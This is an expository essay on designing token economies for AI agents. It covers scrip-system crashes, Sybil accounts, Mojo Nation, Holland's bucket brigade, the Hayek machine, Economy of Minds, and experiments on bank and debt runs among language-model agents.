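Sybil identities are useful even when new accounts come with no free tokens, because an agent with three accounts is three times as likely to get each job. But the benefit of each extra account shrinks quickly. With k = 5, an agent that finds work half as often as it makes requests can pay for 49% of its requests. Doubling its chance of finding work raises this to 83%, and doubling it again raises it to 98%. A modest charge for opening an account may therefore deter most agents if the operator introduces it early. Once many agents have extra accounts, the others struggle to find work and have a stronger reason to open their own.

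A few agents with many accounts can help the group. They earn what they need quickly, stop competing for work, and nearly always have tokens to spend. But the same process can cause a crash. In one of Kash and colleagues' examples, the system crashed at between 10.25 and 10.5 tokens per agent when no agent had extra accounts. When a fifth of the agents each opened one extra account, it crashed at 9.5, a level at which it had previously performed close to its best.

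Collusion is mostly beneficial in this model. Agents that pool their tokens run out less often and work less to build up reserves, which leaves more work for others. Colluders with small reserves can also bring on a crash, so the operator may need to reduce the token supply. Loans would have similar benefits because they let an agent buy when its balance is zero, but borrowers might escape their debts by changing names. These results assume that colluders can't take on jobs for one another. Copies of one AI agent probably could, and they would then compete for work as Sybils do.

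### The babysitting co-operative

The best-known scrip system belonged to the Capitol Hill Baby Sitting Co-operative in Washington. Its roughly 200 members paid one another for babysitting with scrip, each piece worth half an hour. In the account that the economist Paul Krugman popularized, members wanted to save scrip for future evenings out, so they went out less and looked for more babysitting. But they could earn scrip only when others went out, so nobody could save more and activity fell. The co-op first tried requiring members to go out more often. When that failed, it issued more scrip, which worked.

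The original account, Sweeney and Sweeney's *Monetary Theory and the Great Capitol Hill Baby Sitting Co-op Crisis* (1977), is less cheerful and was written while the co-op had too much scrip. Its opening paragraphs, reproduced in kitchen table math's *boom and bust* (2011), explain that the co-op had been increasing scrip per member by running budget deficits. The co-op's constitution fixed the price of half an hour of babysitting at one unit, so prices couldn't rise and babysitters became scarce instead. Few members blamed the money supply, and most thought that others weren't doing their share. Marginal Revolution's *The baby sitting co-op story, examined in light of the original source* (2011) attributes the earlier shortage of scrip to the co-op's budget too, describing it as "contractionary fiscal policy".

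The co-op therefore had both failures in the model, but it was a single group, and nobody measured how much its members wanted to save. *The Great Capitol Hill Baby Sitting Co-op* (Hens, Schenk-Hoppé and Vogt, 2007) proves that a similar market with fixed prices has an optimal quantity of money. An earlier version, *On the micro-foundations of money* (2003), reports a laboratory experiment that supported this approach. The market in their model can be inefficient but doesn't crash, because participants lose nothing directly by serving others. This suggests that AI agents with idle capacity would be less prone to crashes than busy ones.

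### Mojo Nation

Mojo Nation was an early attempt to build an economy of software agents. In July 2000, its co-founder Jim McCoy told Wired that the aim was a file-sharing economy in which agents, servers and search engines could agree on prices and pay each other (McCullagh 2000, *Get Your Music Mojo Working*). Each user ran an agent that rented out the user's disk space, bandwidth and processing power for tokens called Mojo, then spent them on pieces of files held by other users' agents. The agents were simple programs, far less capable than those built on language models.

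Salon's *The Mojo solution* (2000) reports that each of the software's 2,000 testers received 1 million Mojo, while later users would have to earn theirs. A song cost about 10,000 Mojo, so each tester could buy roughly 100 songs before doing any work. Users set their own prices, and the company planned to charge 2% for exchanging Mojo and dollars.

Open pricing soon caused problems because some users set an outrageously high price for answering the "Hello" message that agents had to exchange to establish a connection. This drained other users' accounts, and the company responded by handing out more Mojo, as McCoy (2005) recalls in a discussion of *The Mojo Nation Story*. The other agents presumably had no rule against overpaying for a routine message. A language model might detect such a price, but an operator that wanted fast, cheap payments might not have a model check each one.

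Daniel Nagy, who had studied Mojo Nation while designing another digital currency, argued in the same discussion that hyperinflation had caused its failure. He thought the company had issued Mojo without receiving any service in return and then had to keep issuing more. McCoy agreed that there had been inflation but denied that it contributed to the failure. Warner (2012) reports in *Resurrecting Mojo Nation* that users also hoarded Mojo because the software displayed their balance like a game score, but Warner joined a successor company later and was repeating what others had said.

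The network had more basic problems than its currency. *Experiences Deploying a Large-Scale Emergent Network* (Wilcox-O'Hearn, 2002), a paper by one of its developers, reports that over 100,000 people used the software before the network closed in February 2002. In two separate months, between 80% and 84% of users left within an hour and never returned. For most of its life the network had only 100 to 600 persistent machines, so the files people wanted were often unavailable, which drove more people away. In October 2000, an article on the website Slashdot raised downloads from 300 a day to almost 10,000. The single server that introduced new machines to the network was overloaded, and the network was unusable for days.

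Schear (2005) adds in the first part of *The Mojo Nation Story* that the company ran out of funding and never properly tested its mint. Mojo Nation is therefore good evidence that users will exploit automatic payments, but weak evidence about whether a well-managed computing currency could last.

### Rules for issuing tokens

An operator has to decide how the number of tokens should change as its group does. Four possible rules have different weaknesses:

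| Rule | If copying doubles the number of agents | Other weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed supply | Each agent has half as many tokens on average, so more requests fail | Nothing replaces hoarded or lost tokens |
| Supply tied to membership | Works well if the copies trade normally, but can crash if they only collect tokens | Members may spend their grant and leave |
| Tokens that lose value | Doesn't solve the shortage, and the supply keeps shrinking without new issues | Agents keep small reserves and can't pay for a burst of requests |
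| Credits for processing time | The provider's customers have to queue if they all redeem credits and capacity stays the same | Savings lose value when computing gets cheaper |

If the token supply were fixed and a group doubled by copying its agents, the average would fall from 2.5 tokens per agent to 1.25. With the costs and benefits above, the share of requests that fail would rise from 17% to about 43%. The shortage would be worse at first, because the copies would start with no tokens.

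If the operator instead gave each new account 2.5 tokens, the average would stay the same and the group could trade as before. This assumes that the copies make their own requests and do their share of the work. Suppose 1,000 agents have 2,500 tokens between them, and somebody opens 200 fake accounts, collects another 500 tokens and spends them. The real agents now have an average of three tokens each, which is enough for a crash. Honest visitors can have the same effect if they spend their grant and soon leave, and Mojo Nation had many users who stayed only briefly.

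Kash and colleagues prefer that newcomers join with no tokens and that the operator lower the price as the group grows. If the population doubles, the operator halves the price, so each token buys twice as much. Existing members gain nothing by leaving and rejoining, and the operator doesn't have to recalculate everyone's balance. Karma, a 2003 design for peer-to-peer networks, adjusted the money supply instead, which Kash and colleagues warn can require a lot of computation across the whole system. But changing the price doesn't solve the Sybil problem. An operator that mistakes fake accounts for new members will cut the price too far, which has the same effect as issuing too many tokens.

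Tokens that lose value give hoarders a reason to spend. They also make ordinary agents less willing to work for tokens they won't need soon, as if the agents had become more impatient. The agents' thresholds therefore fall, and the system may crash at a token supply it could previously handle. Depreciation suits agents with a steady flow of small jobs better than agents that need to save for an occasional burst of work.

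Computing credits are less exposed to a crash of this kind, because a provider has promised to redeem them even if no other agent accepts them. But they lose value when computing gets cheaper, and agents that owe them gain by the same amount. If agents expect the fall, they will spend their credits early and ask for more credits per job. Setting the credits' value in dollars protects holders, but if the price of computing halves, the provider has to supply twice as much processing for each credit.

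Cheaper computing can also raise or lower the number of tokens a group needs under ordinary scrip. It lowers the cost of serving others, c, so agents are willing to work for larger reserves. If c falls from 0.3 to 0.15 and the group has 2.5 tokens per agent, the threshold rises from 5 to 8 and the share of requests that fail rises from 17% to 24%, so the group needs more tokens. But cheaper computing may also let agents do the work themselves or buy it elsewhere, as Warner notes of shared storage, which has to compete with falling disk prices. Outside service then acts like altruism, and the group needs fewer tokens. An operator can tell which case it faces from its agents' balances. If many agents have no tokens, it should issue more or lower the price. If most have stopped volunteering because they have all the tokens they want, it should reduce the supply or raise the price before the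 rest stop too.

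## Payments between agents that solve a problem together

In a scrip system, agents earn scrip for services that somebody requested. Deciding whom to pay is harder when several agents work on one problem in turn and only the finished answer earns anything. Suppose a client pays 100 units for a correct answer to a legal question. Agent A finds the right court record, agent B translates it and agent C writes the answer. The client deals only with C, but C could not have answered without the others. Computer scientists call this the credit assignment problem, where "credit" means responsibility for a success, not lending.

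One solution is for each agent to buy the unfinished job from the agent before it and sell it to the next. C pays B for the translation and B pays A for the record. Nobody has to calculate how much A contributed, as long as B can tell a useful record from a useless one.

### Holland's bucket brigade

*Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (Holland, 1985) describes such payments for programs made of many if-then rules, like those of the 1990 traders that learned to use money. Each rule has a strength, which works like a bank balance. When several rules fit a situation, each bids a fraction of its strength, such as an eighth, and rules with more specific conditions bid more. The highest bidders act, and each pays its bid to the rules whose messages triggered it. When a reward arrives from outside, all the rules active then share it equally.

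Suppose A, B and C are rules that start with a strength of 80 and always bid an eighth of it:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| After one success | 80 | 80 | 170 |
| After two | 80 | 91.3 | 248.8 |
| After three | 81.4 | 110.9 | 317.7 |

Only C gains from the first success. C then bids more, so B gains from the second, and A gains from the third. A rule that acts n steps before the reward has to wait for about n successes before it gains. To reduce this delay in long chains, Holland proposed a general rule that stays active throughout a task, such as going home. The general rule collects a share of the reward at the end and passes some of it directly to the rule that starts the next trip.

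C's strength stops rising at 800, where its bid equals the reward of 100. The strengths of B and A approach the same level, so in the long run each rule breaks even and its bid measures what the situation is worth.

Holland also considers a parasite, a rule that could collect payments without doing anything useful. Suppose a rule P announces that it has found a court record when it hasn't. If B acts only when it receives the announcement and there is a record to translate, P will often pay its bid and get nothing back. Its strength falls until it no longer wins the bidding.

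### The Hayek machine

Systems like Holland's rarely produced stable chains more than a few rules long, according to Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*. Eric Baum's alternative was the Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek. Baum (1996), in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, describes a price mechanism under which a new agent can enter only if it has a higher expected value than its direct competitors. In the 2000 version, each agent is a small program with its own money, and the agents take turns as follows:

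1. Each agent tries out its actions on a simulated copy of the current situation and estimates what the result would be worth.
2. It bids this estimate or all its money, whichever is less.
3. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner and becomes the only agent allowed to act.
4. It acts, collects any outside reward and receives the winning bid in the next auction.

In the legal example, the payments might look like this:

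| Agent | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 to the system | 50 from B | 30 |
| B | 50 to A | 80 from C | 30 |
| C | 80 to B | 100 from the client | 20 |

A earns 30, although the client never pays it directly. If another agent could find the record equally well, it could bid 30, take A's place and still make 20. Such competition pushes the first bid towards 50. An agent that bids 40 and finds the wrong record loses all 40, because B won't buy that record.

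An agent that has more than ten times the standard starting sum creates a mutated copy of itself. It gives the copy that starting sum and later takes about a tenth of the copy's profit. Agents also pay a tiny tax on each instruction they run. The system removes any agent whose money falls below its starting sum and returns the remaining money to the agent's creator.

Baum and Durdanovic tested the Hayek machine on a puzzle that involves copying a stack of coloured blocks by moving other blocks between three stacks. Agents earned a reward only for a complete copy. With a built-in function for counting correctly placed blocks, the best run started from random programs and learned to solve almost 90% of puzzles with 200-block stacks, using hundreds of agents in sequence. The other learning methods they tried had the same function but solved stacks of at most eight blocks. Without it, the Hayek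 machine solved stacks of about 50. The machine also learned to solve about half of a Rubik's cube before it stopped improving.

### Conservation of money and secure property

Baum and Durdanovic attribute this success to two conditions. Money is conserved, so whatever one agent pays, another receives. Property rights are secure, so everything has an owner and nobody can take it without the owner's consent. In the Hayek machine, the winner of an auction owns the whole situation. It can refuse to sell by outbidding everyone else, which costs nothing because it pays itself.

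Payments between agents then cancel out. In the table, the three profits add up to 80, which is the client's 100 minus the 20 that A paid the system. If every agent accepts only profitable trades, a newcomer can make money only by increasing what the group earns from outside.

A parasite, P, can profit if the system creates money. Suppose every new agent receives 25 newly created units. P pays 20 for the first turn and does nothing. A newcomer that can't yet judge the situation pays P its 25 for the next turn, also achieves nothing and goes broke. P has made 5 units although nobody has answered the client's question, and it can repeat this as long as newcomers keep arriving. In the Hayek machine, the newcomer's creator would have provided the 25 units and would eventually run out of money.

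Baum and Durdanovic saw such failures in practice. When new agents started with money from outside, or a bug created money, the agents soon learned to exploit the extra money and stopped cooperating on the puzzles. Money can also leave the economy too quickly. In the legal example, a tax of 30 units per turn would make A and B break even and C lose 10. In the experiments, high taxes left a population of essentially random programs.

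Insecure property lets a parasite take money that others have earned. Suppose P can be active at the same time as C, and the two split the client's 100 equally, as they would under Holland's rules. P bids 10, does nothing and makes a profit of 40. C paid 80 for its turn, so it loses 30. If four parasites join C, each share is only 20. C can then afford to pay B at most 20, and B can pay A no more than that, so A can't profit from a turn that cost it 20. Each parasite profits until together they destroy the chain that earns the reward.

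Choosing auction winners at random, with better odds for higher bidders, also weakens property rights because an owner can't be sure of keeping control. When Baum and Durdanovic changed only this rule, the machine never solved puzzles with more than six blocks. Long chains are probably especially vulnerable. If the right agent wins each auction 80% of the time, ten auctions in a row go to the right agents only 11% of the time.

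### Markets inside computers

The idea that programs need property rights is older. In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) proposed "agoric" systems, from the Greek word for a marketplace, in which programs buy processor time, storage and services from one another. A machine's owner charges the programs that use it, and those programs pass the cost on to whoever they serve.

Their main argument is that no central scheduler can have information about the value of every task, but prices can convey much of it. Suppose a search uses three seconds of processor time at 2 units per second, plus storage that costs 1 unit. The search costs 7 units, so the search program should run it only for customers who will pay more than that. If other programs urgently need the processor and its price rises to 5 units per second, a search costs 16 units, and searches worth less than that stop.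 The search program doesn't need information about what the other programs are doing.

Miller and Drexler compare property rights to encapsulation, the programming practice of preventing one part of a program from changing another part's data. Encapsulation could also cover resources, so that each program has its own and can trade them. Their companion paper, *Comparative Ecology*, adds currencies that only their issuers can create and identities that nobody can forge. A computer can make theft and forgery impossible instead of only punishing them afterwards, as a court does.

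Companies exist partly because bargaining over each task would cost too much, and for small enough transactions even keeping accounts is too expensive. Miller and Drexler therefore expected programs to form something like firms, with central control within each firm and trade between firms, instead of trading over every small operation. In an online discussion, *Why didn't Agoric Computing become popular*, one commenter doubted that the approach solved any problem that software engineers couldn't already solve.

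### Economy of Minds

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) applied Baum's approach to language models. All the agents in a group use the same model but differ in their instructions, bids and money. Each agent has one instruction for when to offer to act and another for what to do. The highest bidder among those that offer takes the next turn and pays the previous actor. The first actor pays the system, and the last receives the reward for the result.

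Each new agent automatically bids slightly more than its highest-bidding competitor the first time it offers to act, so it always gets one turn, and it keeps that bid permanently. If A bids 20 and earns 50, a modified copy might enter at 21, another at 22, and so on until further entrants would lose money. Qi and colleagues prove that this process brings bids close to the value of a turn, assuming that similar situations recur, payoffs are stable and good new agents keep appearing. They also tried letting the language model set bids, but fixed bids worked best. They relate this to Baum's earlier finding that adjustable bids can cause speculative bubbles.

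Agents also pay rent every few tasks. The system removes agents that run out of money and adds either a variation on the richest agent or a corrected version of a failed one. A language model writes the new agent's instructions. Before testing a group, Qi and colleagues freeze its members and bids and turn off payments.

They tried the system on five kinds of task, mostly with agents that could do only part of the work. In mathematics, for example, separate agents planned, carried out and checked each step, and could write only short answers. In financial research, each agent had one of four tools. The comparison systems included single agents with access to everything and groups that debated without payments:

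| Task | Economy of Minds | Comparison systems |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B | 57.0% | Single agent: 51.9% |
| Mathematics, Gemma 2 9B | 45.1% | Single agent: 44.3% |
| Financial research | 60% | Single agent: 45%; debating group: 50%; agents that share experience: 50% |
| Scientific research | 8.5% on average, 20% at best | Agents that share experience: 1.8% on average, 5% at best |
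| Chip design, energy × time (lower is better) | 39.3 | Single agent: 43.1; conventional optimiser: 80.2 |
| Cost of moving data between clouds | $673 on average, $657 at best | Evolutionary coding agent: $930; repeated attempts by a group: $999 |

Both groups improved greatly with training, the Llama group from 15.9% and the Gemma group from 4.2%. The advantage over a single agent is less certain. The Llama group's best run scored 57.0%, but its mean was 43.9%, below the single agent's 51.9%. The finance and science tests had only 20 questions each, so 60% against 50% in finance is a difference of two questions. In chip design, a single agent reached 43.1, so most of the gain over the conventional optimiser came from using a language model at all.

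### Which parts of the economy mattered

Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the system, a method known as ablation. In finance, the average scores were:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 52.5% |
| Without auctions | 48.0% |
| Without variations on successful agents | 33.5% |
| Without corrected versions of failed agents | 26.0% |

Removing the auctions reduced the number of correct answers by less than one in every 20 questions, while removing the step that learns from failed agents reduced it by more than five. Most of the benefit in this test therefore came from rewriting the agents' instructions. Auctions and payments may still have helped to identify which agents to rewrite, but the test is weaker evidence that prices help than the headline results suggest.

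In mathematics, charging ten times the rent lowered the average score from 43.9% to 41.8%. Cutting rewards to a fifth lowered it to 39.0%, and quadrupling them lowered it to 40.9%. These changes did much less damage than high taxes did in the Hayek machine, possibly because even a badly chosen language model, unlike a random program, can do some useful work.

The instructions became more specialised. In a scientific run, the agent that did calculations learned to count equations against unknowns and to substitute its answers into the original equations. An early success had taken ten turns, with repeated visits to a separate checking agent, but a later problem took three turns and no separate check. Qi and colleagues also added an agent with all four tools to the finance group to see whether it would take over. Agents of this type multiplied briefly and then fell back to one, while specialists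 grew in number.

It is unclear whether the results justify the cost. Each experiment used at most one H200, a powerful graphics processor, plus paid access to commercial models, but Qi and colleagues don't give a total cost. At each step, every agent has to check whether to offer to act, so the three-turn solution in a group of 14 agents required about 42 checks. The agents' rent doesn't depend on how much computing they use, whereas agents in the Hayek machine paid for each instruction. John (2026) reports in *Building an Economy of AI Minds* that the researchers plan to compare groups and single models with equal computing budgets.

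### One designer or an open market

These systems are most relevant to a company that runs its own agents, because it can define success, record every payment and delete agents that perform badly, as the designers did. John notes that people still write the rules in Economy of Minds and that the groups have had only 10 to 17 agents. An open market has many principals, who disagree about what they want and can't delete one another's agents.

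The outside reward would be a weak point in such a market. In the legal example, the chain depends on the client recognising a correct answer. If the client pays for a convincing but wrong answer, C can pay well for misleading translations, and B can pay well for misleading records. Agents can then grow rich without solving the problem, much as they could if a bug created money.

Bankruptcy is also less effective when a failed agent can return under another name, as in Friedman and Resnick's model. On an open platform that gives money to newcomers, an operator could open new accounts and have them spend that money on turns from its old ones.

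Agents that collude can't enrich their group by paying one another, because those payments cancel out. Qi and colleagues prove that a cartel disappears if it loses money in its dealings with outsiders and would continue to do so whichever members remained. But a cartel that at least breaks even with outsiders may survive, and could become a monopoly.

Property rights would also be harder to secure in a real market, where thousands of agents act at once, than in the Hayek machine, which gives one agent at a time control of the whole situation. One agent could overload a shared server, for instance, without compensating those it slows down. Neither system tests ordinary bargaining, since an agent can't negotiate over its bid or break a contract, so Project Deal is better evidence of how agents haggle. The Hayek machine is more informative about what happens when badly designed payments shape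 a population over many generations.

### Debt and the creation of money

Agents in both systems cannot borrow. The Hayek machine limits an agent's bid to the money it has, so a newcomer with 25 units cannot pay 80 for a turn that would earn it 100. The newcomer's starting money is closer to an investment than a loan, because its creator takes a share of its profit rather than a fixed repayment.

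Economy of Minds has no lending either, but its published algorithm allows agents to overspend briefly. It subtracts the winning bid without checking whether the bidder can afford it. Suppose B has 30 units, pays A 50 and then produces a translation that nobody wants. B ends the task with −20, so the system deletes B, restores the other agents' earlier balances and runs the task again. A loses the 50 it received from B, but it can earn money again on the next attempt.

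A real market can rarely rewind a task, because A may already have spent the money. If a platform deleted B and let A keep all 50 units, the two accounts would together hold 20 units more than before. Operators could exploit this by having one agent overspend on another and then go bankrupt. The platform can avoid creating money by covering the 20 from its own reserves or by making A bear the loss. If A bears it, A has in effect lent B the 20, so before accepting B's bid it needs to know whether B can repay.

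## Runs on agents that borrow

An agent that could eventually repay all its debts may still fail if its creditors all demand their money now. Economists call this rush to get paid first a run. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983), by Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig, gives the standard explanation. The bank in their model lets depositors withdraw at any time, but its assets pay well only if it holds on to them. Such a bank can fail just because depositors fear it will, even if its assets are sound.

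Suppose an agent owes ten creditors 1 each and owns ten units of assets. A unit pays 1.2 if the agent holds it until next month and 0.6 if the agent sells it now. Each creditor can take its 1 now, or wait and get an equal share of what the remaining assets pay. To repay one creditor now, the agent has to sell 1.67 units, which would have paid 2 next month. If w creditors withdraw, the others therefore share 12 − 2w:

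| Creditors who withdraw now | Each of the others gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0 |

A creditor that expects everyone else to wait should wait too and collect 1.2. If it expects three others to withdraw, it would collect only 0.86 by waiting, so it and any other creditor that expects the same should withdraw. If all ten try to withdraw, the borrowing agent sells everything for 6 and can repay only six of them. Everyone waiting and everyone withdrawing are both equilibria, even though the assets are equally good in both.

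The model doesn't predict which equilibrium will occur. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, by Shreshth Rajan and Christopher Ruaño, applies it to Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023. The bank had $173.1 billion in deposits, $13.0 billion in liquid assets and $174.0 billion in assets that were slow to sell. If selling those assets quickly meant a 15% discount, as Rajan and Ruaño assume, depositors would have recovered 93 cents per dollar if they had all run. About 24% of deposits left in one day before the authorities closed the bank. *A Risk Mitigation Model of Monetary Ecosystem with Stablecoins* (2025) presents the bank's failure as a real case of the theory, since the bank relied heavily on uninsured deposits. Insured depositors have no reason to run, because they get their money whatever the others do. But the bank also had large unrealised losses, so fear was not its depositors'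 only reason to withdraw.

### When debts fall due at different times

An agent might try to avoid runs by staggering the dates its debts fall due, so that only a few creditors can leave on any one day. *Dynamic Debt Runs* (He and Xiong, 2009) shows that a run can still happen, a few creditors at a time. In the paper's model, a creditor whose loan falls due can take its money or renew. If it renews, it is locked in while other creditors' loans fall due, and those creditors may leave and force the borrower to sell its assets at a discount.

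Everyone can see the value of the assets, which changes over time. Suppose a creditor with no rivals would renew whenever the assets were worth at least 80. If other creditors also leave below 80, renewing at 81 is risky, because the value could fall to 79 and the others could leave while this creditor is locked in. So it renews only above, say, 85. The others make the same calculation and raise their limits, which gives the first creditor a reason to raise its limit again, in what He and Xiong call a "rat race".

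The rat race ends at a single threshold, so this model has one equilibrium rather than two. Every creditor renews if the assets are valuable enough and leaves if their value is low enough, whatever the others do. Because the value may drift to either extreme, creditors can work backwards from what others would do there. The resulting threshold can be so high that creditors leave even when an immediate sale of the assets would cover every debt, because they worry that a later sale would raise too little.

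Some obvious remedies can backfire. If the borrower offers more interest to creditors who renew, less is left for the others, who then have a reason to demand more in advance. *Dynamic Debt Runs* (He and Xiong, 2012), the published version of the model, adds that when asset values are volatile enough, lengthening the debts or keeping the borrower operating for a while can make runs worse. Longer debts presumably do so because the value has more time to fall while a creditor is locked in.

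### Three tests of language models

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* puts language models in both situations. In September 2026, Zhenhao Fu, Ruipeng Xu and Qibing Ren ran FRAIL, a set of experiments with three environments.

In the bank run, 15 depositors have 15 units in a bank with 1.125 in cash and 15.075 in long-term assets, almost exactly Silicon Valley Bank's proportions. Depositors can withdraw at face value in any of 12 rounds, or stay to the end and get 1.114 per unit. The assets pay 1.131 per unit at the end but only 0.85 if the bank sells them early. Once the cash is gone, each unit withdrawn makes the bank sell assets that would have paid 1.33 at the end, and cancels a debt of only 1.114. After 8.48 units of withdrawals, the remaining assets can no longer cover the remaining deposits and the bank fails.

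In the debt rollover, a borrower owes eight creditors 1 each, plus 2% interest per round for seven rounds. Two loans fall due in each of rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7, and a creditor that renews can choose again in the next round. The borrower has 0.2 in cash, and its first assets mature in round 4. Before then, it can pay creditors only by selling assets at 70% of their final value. It survives if one creditor leaves before round 4 but becomes insolvent if a second does.

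The third environment is a crowdfunding campaign. Fifteen backers can each pledge 1 to a project that needs 14 within nine rounds. A backer gets 1.15 if the project launches and a refund if it doesn't. Unpledged money earns 3% a round and pledged money earns nothing, so each backer would prefer the others to pledge first.

Fu, Xu and Ren tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, MiniMax M3 and the "flash" versions of GLM 5.3, Qwen 3.8 and DeepSeek 4.1. They ran five episodes for each combination of model, environment and mechanism, with every agent in an episode using the same model. Each agent reported the probability that it would take an action, such as withdrawing a deposit, and the program drew its action at random with that probability. In the version with no mechanism, agents saw their own position and the previous round's totals, and could not communicate.

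Without a mechanism, 77% of bank-run episodes and 83% of debt-rollover episodes ended in failure, compared with 23% of crowdfunding episodes. Hesitation does less harm in crowdfunding because a backer that waits doesn't damage the project. Of the 29 failures in debt rollover, 26 came before the borrower's first assets matured, when two departures were enough to cause failure.

In all five episodes, the DeepSeek agents saved the bank but ruined the borrower. The Claude agents lost the bank every time but saved the borrower in three of five episodes. Five episodes per model are too few to rank the models reliably, since even a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 57% to 100%.

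### Paying, signing and joining together

The three mechanisms let agents commit themselves to stay or, in crowdfunding, to keep their pledge:

- Under paid commitments, the bank, borrower or founder offers bonuses for binding promises. It pays them only if it succeeds.
- Under a central agreement, it asks for promises without pay, and an agent that has signed can leave after one round's notice.
- Under a coalition, the participants organise themselves. Members see one another's holdings and vote on whether to tell outsiders the total. Leaving takes advance notice, and a member that leaves can't rejoin.

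All three reduced failures in every environment:

| Mechanism | Bank run | Debt rollover | Crowdfunding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 83% | 23% |
| Paid commitments | 46% | 49% | 3% |
| Central agreement | 29% | 37% | 14% |
| Coalition | 26% | 43% | 14% |

The evidence that commitments help is much stronger than the evidence about which kind is best. Coalitions beat central agreements in bank runs by one episode out of 35, and central agreements beat coalitions in debt rollover by two. Some models gained nothing from a mechanism that helped others. Coalitions raised Claude's successes in bank runs from zero to five, but the bank still failed every time with GPT-5.6 Terra.

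Payment did best at getting projects launched, mainly because the Claude backers launched only when the founder paid them. But paid projects launched in round 3.3 on average, hardly earlier than with no mechanism (3.4) and much later than with coalitions (1.3), so backers' money sat idle for longer than it did with coalitions. Payment was not the best mechanism in any environment when measured by the total benefit to everyone involved.

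Paid commitments are weaker partly because a promised bonus is another debt. If seven of the 15 depositors, with 1 unit each, agree to stay without pay, the bank survives even if the other eight all leave. If the bank has promised each of the seven a bonus of 0.05, it owes another 0.35 and becomes insolvent if seven of the other eight leave. The banks in the experiment used paid offers sparingly and secured 8.9 units of commitments on average, compared with 10.2 under central agreements and 11.9 under coalitions.

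### Why early commitment matters

The same arithmetic explains much of why timing matters. The bank becomes safe once 6.52 of its 15 units, or about 43%, can't be withdrawn. Coalitions committed an average of 6.35 units in the first round, which is nearly enough. Across the experiments, episodes with more than 45% committed within three rounds succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 37% when the share was 10% or less. Fu, Xu and Ren interpret this pattern as growing confidence, but in the bank run a large commitment prevents failure even if it doesn't make anyone more confident.

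Coalitions also seem to have reassured depositors that had not joined them. With no mechanism, depositors' average reported chance of withdrawing rose towards 53% over the rounds, but under coalitions it stayed near 20% among those that had not joined. One Claude depositor gave a 5% chance of withdrawing because others had committed 5.604 units and nobody had left. Outsiders learned a coalition's total only if its members voted to announce it, so some outsiders may have stayed calm simply because they saw few withdrawals.

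Fu, Xu and Ren repeated the tests on four of the models with different financial parameters. In the easier version, the bank has more cash and its assets pay 1.18, so it can survive about 11.5 units of withdrawals. It still failed in 17 of 20 episodes without a mechanism. In the harder version, it can survive only about 3.7 units, and it failed in every episode without a mechanism. Coalitions still saved it in 15 of 20 episodes, and central agreements saved the borrower in 16 of 20 under harder conditions.

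Fu, Xu and Ren deliberately set the parameters near the tipping point, but these tests weaken the objection that the failures came only from that choice. The tests also complicate the case against payment, because in the harder bank run paid commitments succeeded in ten of 20 episodes and unpaid central agreements in only six.

### Other explanations for the failures

Drawing each depositor's action at random from its reported chance of withdrawing makes failure more likely than it may look. A depositor that reports a 7% chance every round is almost sure that it wants to stay, yet it has a 58% chance of leaving over 12 rounds. The instructions don't tell depositors how many rounds there will be. If all 15 depositors report 7% every round, withdrawals reach 8.7 units on average, which is enough to ruin the bank. The reported chances actually rose far above 7%, so the agents did become alarmed,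 but the random draws may have produced the first withdrawals that alarmed them. Fu, Xu and Ren mention a possible further test in which depositors choose directly whether to withdraw.

The instructions may also have contributed. In the bank run and the debt rollover, the model is told to simulate a depositor or a creditor and is given no goal such as earning the most money. Depositors also read that heavy withdrawals may indicate higher risk. The models may therefore have been imitating nervous people. In the crowdfunding case, by contrast, the model is told only that it is a backer.

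Even so, leaving was not necessarily a mistake. A depositor still in the bank when it fails just past the limit gets about 0.84 per unit. Staying risks losing 0.16 to gain 0.114, so a depositor that can choose only once should stay only if it thinks the bank has at least a 59% chance of surviving.

Because each episode used only one model, the results are weak evidence about markets where agents come from several companies. The DeepSeek depositors stayed calm among copies of themselves, but might not have among GPT depositors that kept withdrawing.

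The experiment's program also made promises unusually reliable by blocking any withdrawal that would have broken a commitment and guaranteeing that announcements were true. To match this, an open market would need a platform that could freeze accounts, or penalties large enough to make leaving unprofitable. The mechanisms also gave agents newer information, because agents heard about new commitments immediately but saw ordinary financial figures one round late. This could account for some of the improvement, and the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the commitments themselves.

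### Other experiments with investors and depositors

*Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, avoids several of these problems. Its 30 agents, all using the older model DeepSeek R1, each chose once between redeeming a share in a mutual fund for 1 and staying invested. The instructions told each agent to maximise its own return. Staying paid more if the fund's investments were strong and less if many others redeemed.

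When the investments were so weak or so strong that the others' choices didn't matter, all the agents chose correctly. At intermediate strengths, where "all stay" and "all redeem" are both equilibria, some agents stayed and others redeemed, although all had received the same instructions. They correctly worked out how many others would have to redeem before staying became the worse choice, but disagreed about what the others would do. Some stayed because they expected everyone to choose what was best for the group. Others redeemed because they gave each possibility equal odds or planned for the worst case.

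The agents were more predictable when each received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the investments' strength. All of them assumed that the others would redeem below some cutoff, and redemptions closely followed the theory. Removing all mention of funds and investors from the instructions lowered redemptions, so the financial setting seems to make this model more cautious. Anand and colleagues also tested simple programs that learned by trial and error. When the fund could default, these programs redeemed too often, even when staying was clearly better on average, because each default lowered their estimate of the value of staying.

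Rajan and Ruaño focused more on how fear spreads. They had GPT-4.1-mini play 50 depositors at each of three banks, modelled on Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic and a safer regional bank. Depositors could withdraw or stay, and could write posts that their contacts read in the next round. Rajan and Ruaño used Twitter data to set up the network of contacts. In the main simulation, the first two banks failed after withdrawals of 30% and 40%, while the regional bank lost 6% and survived.

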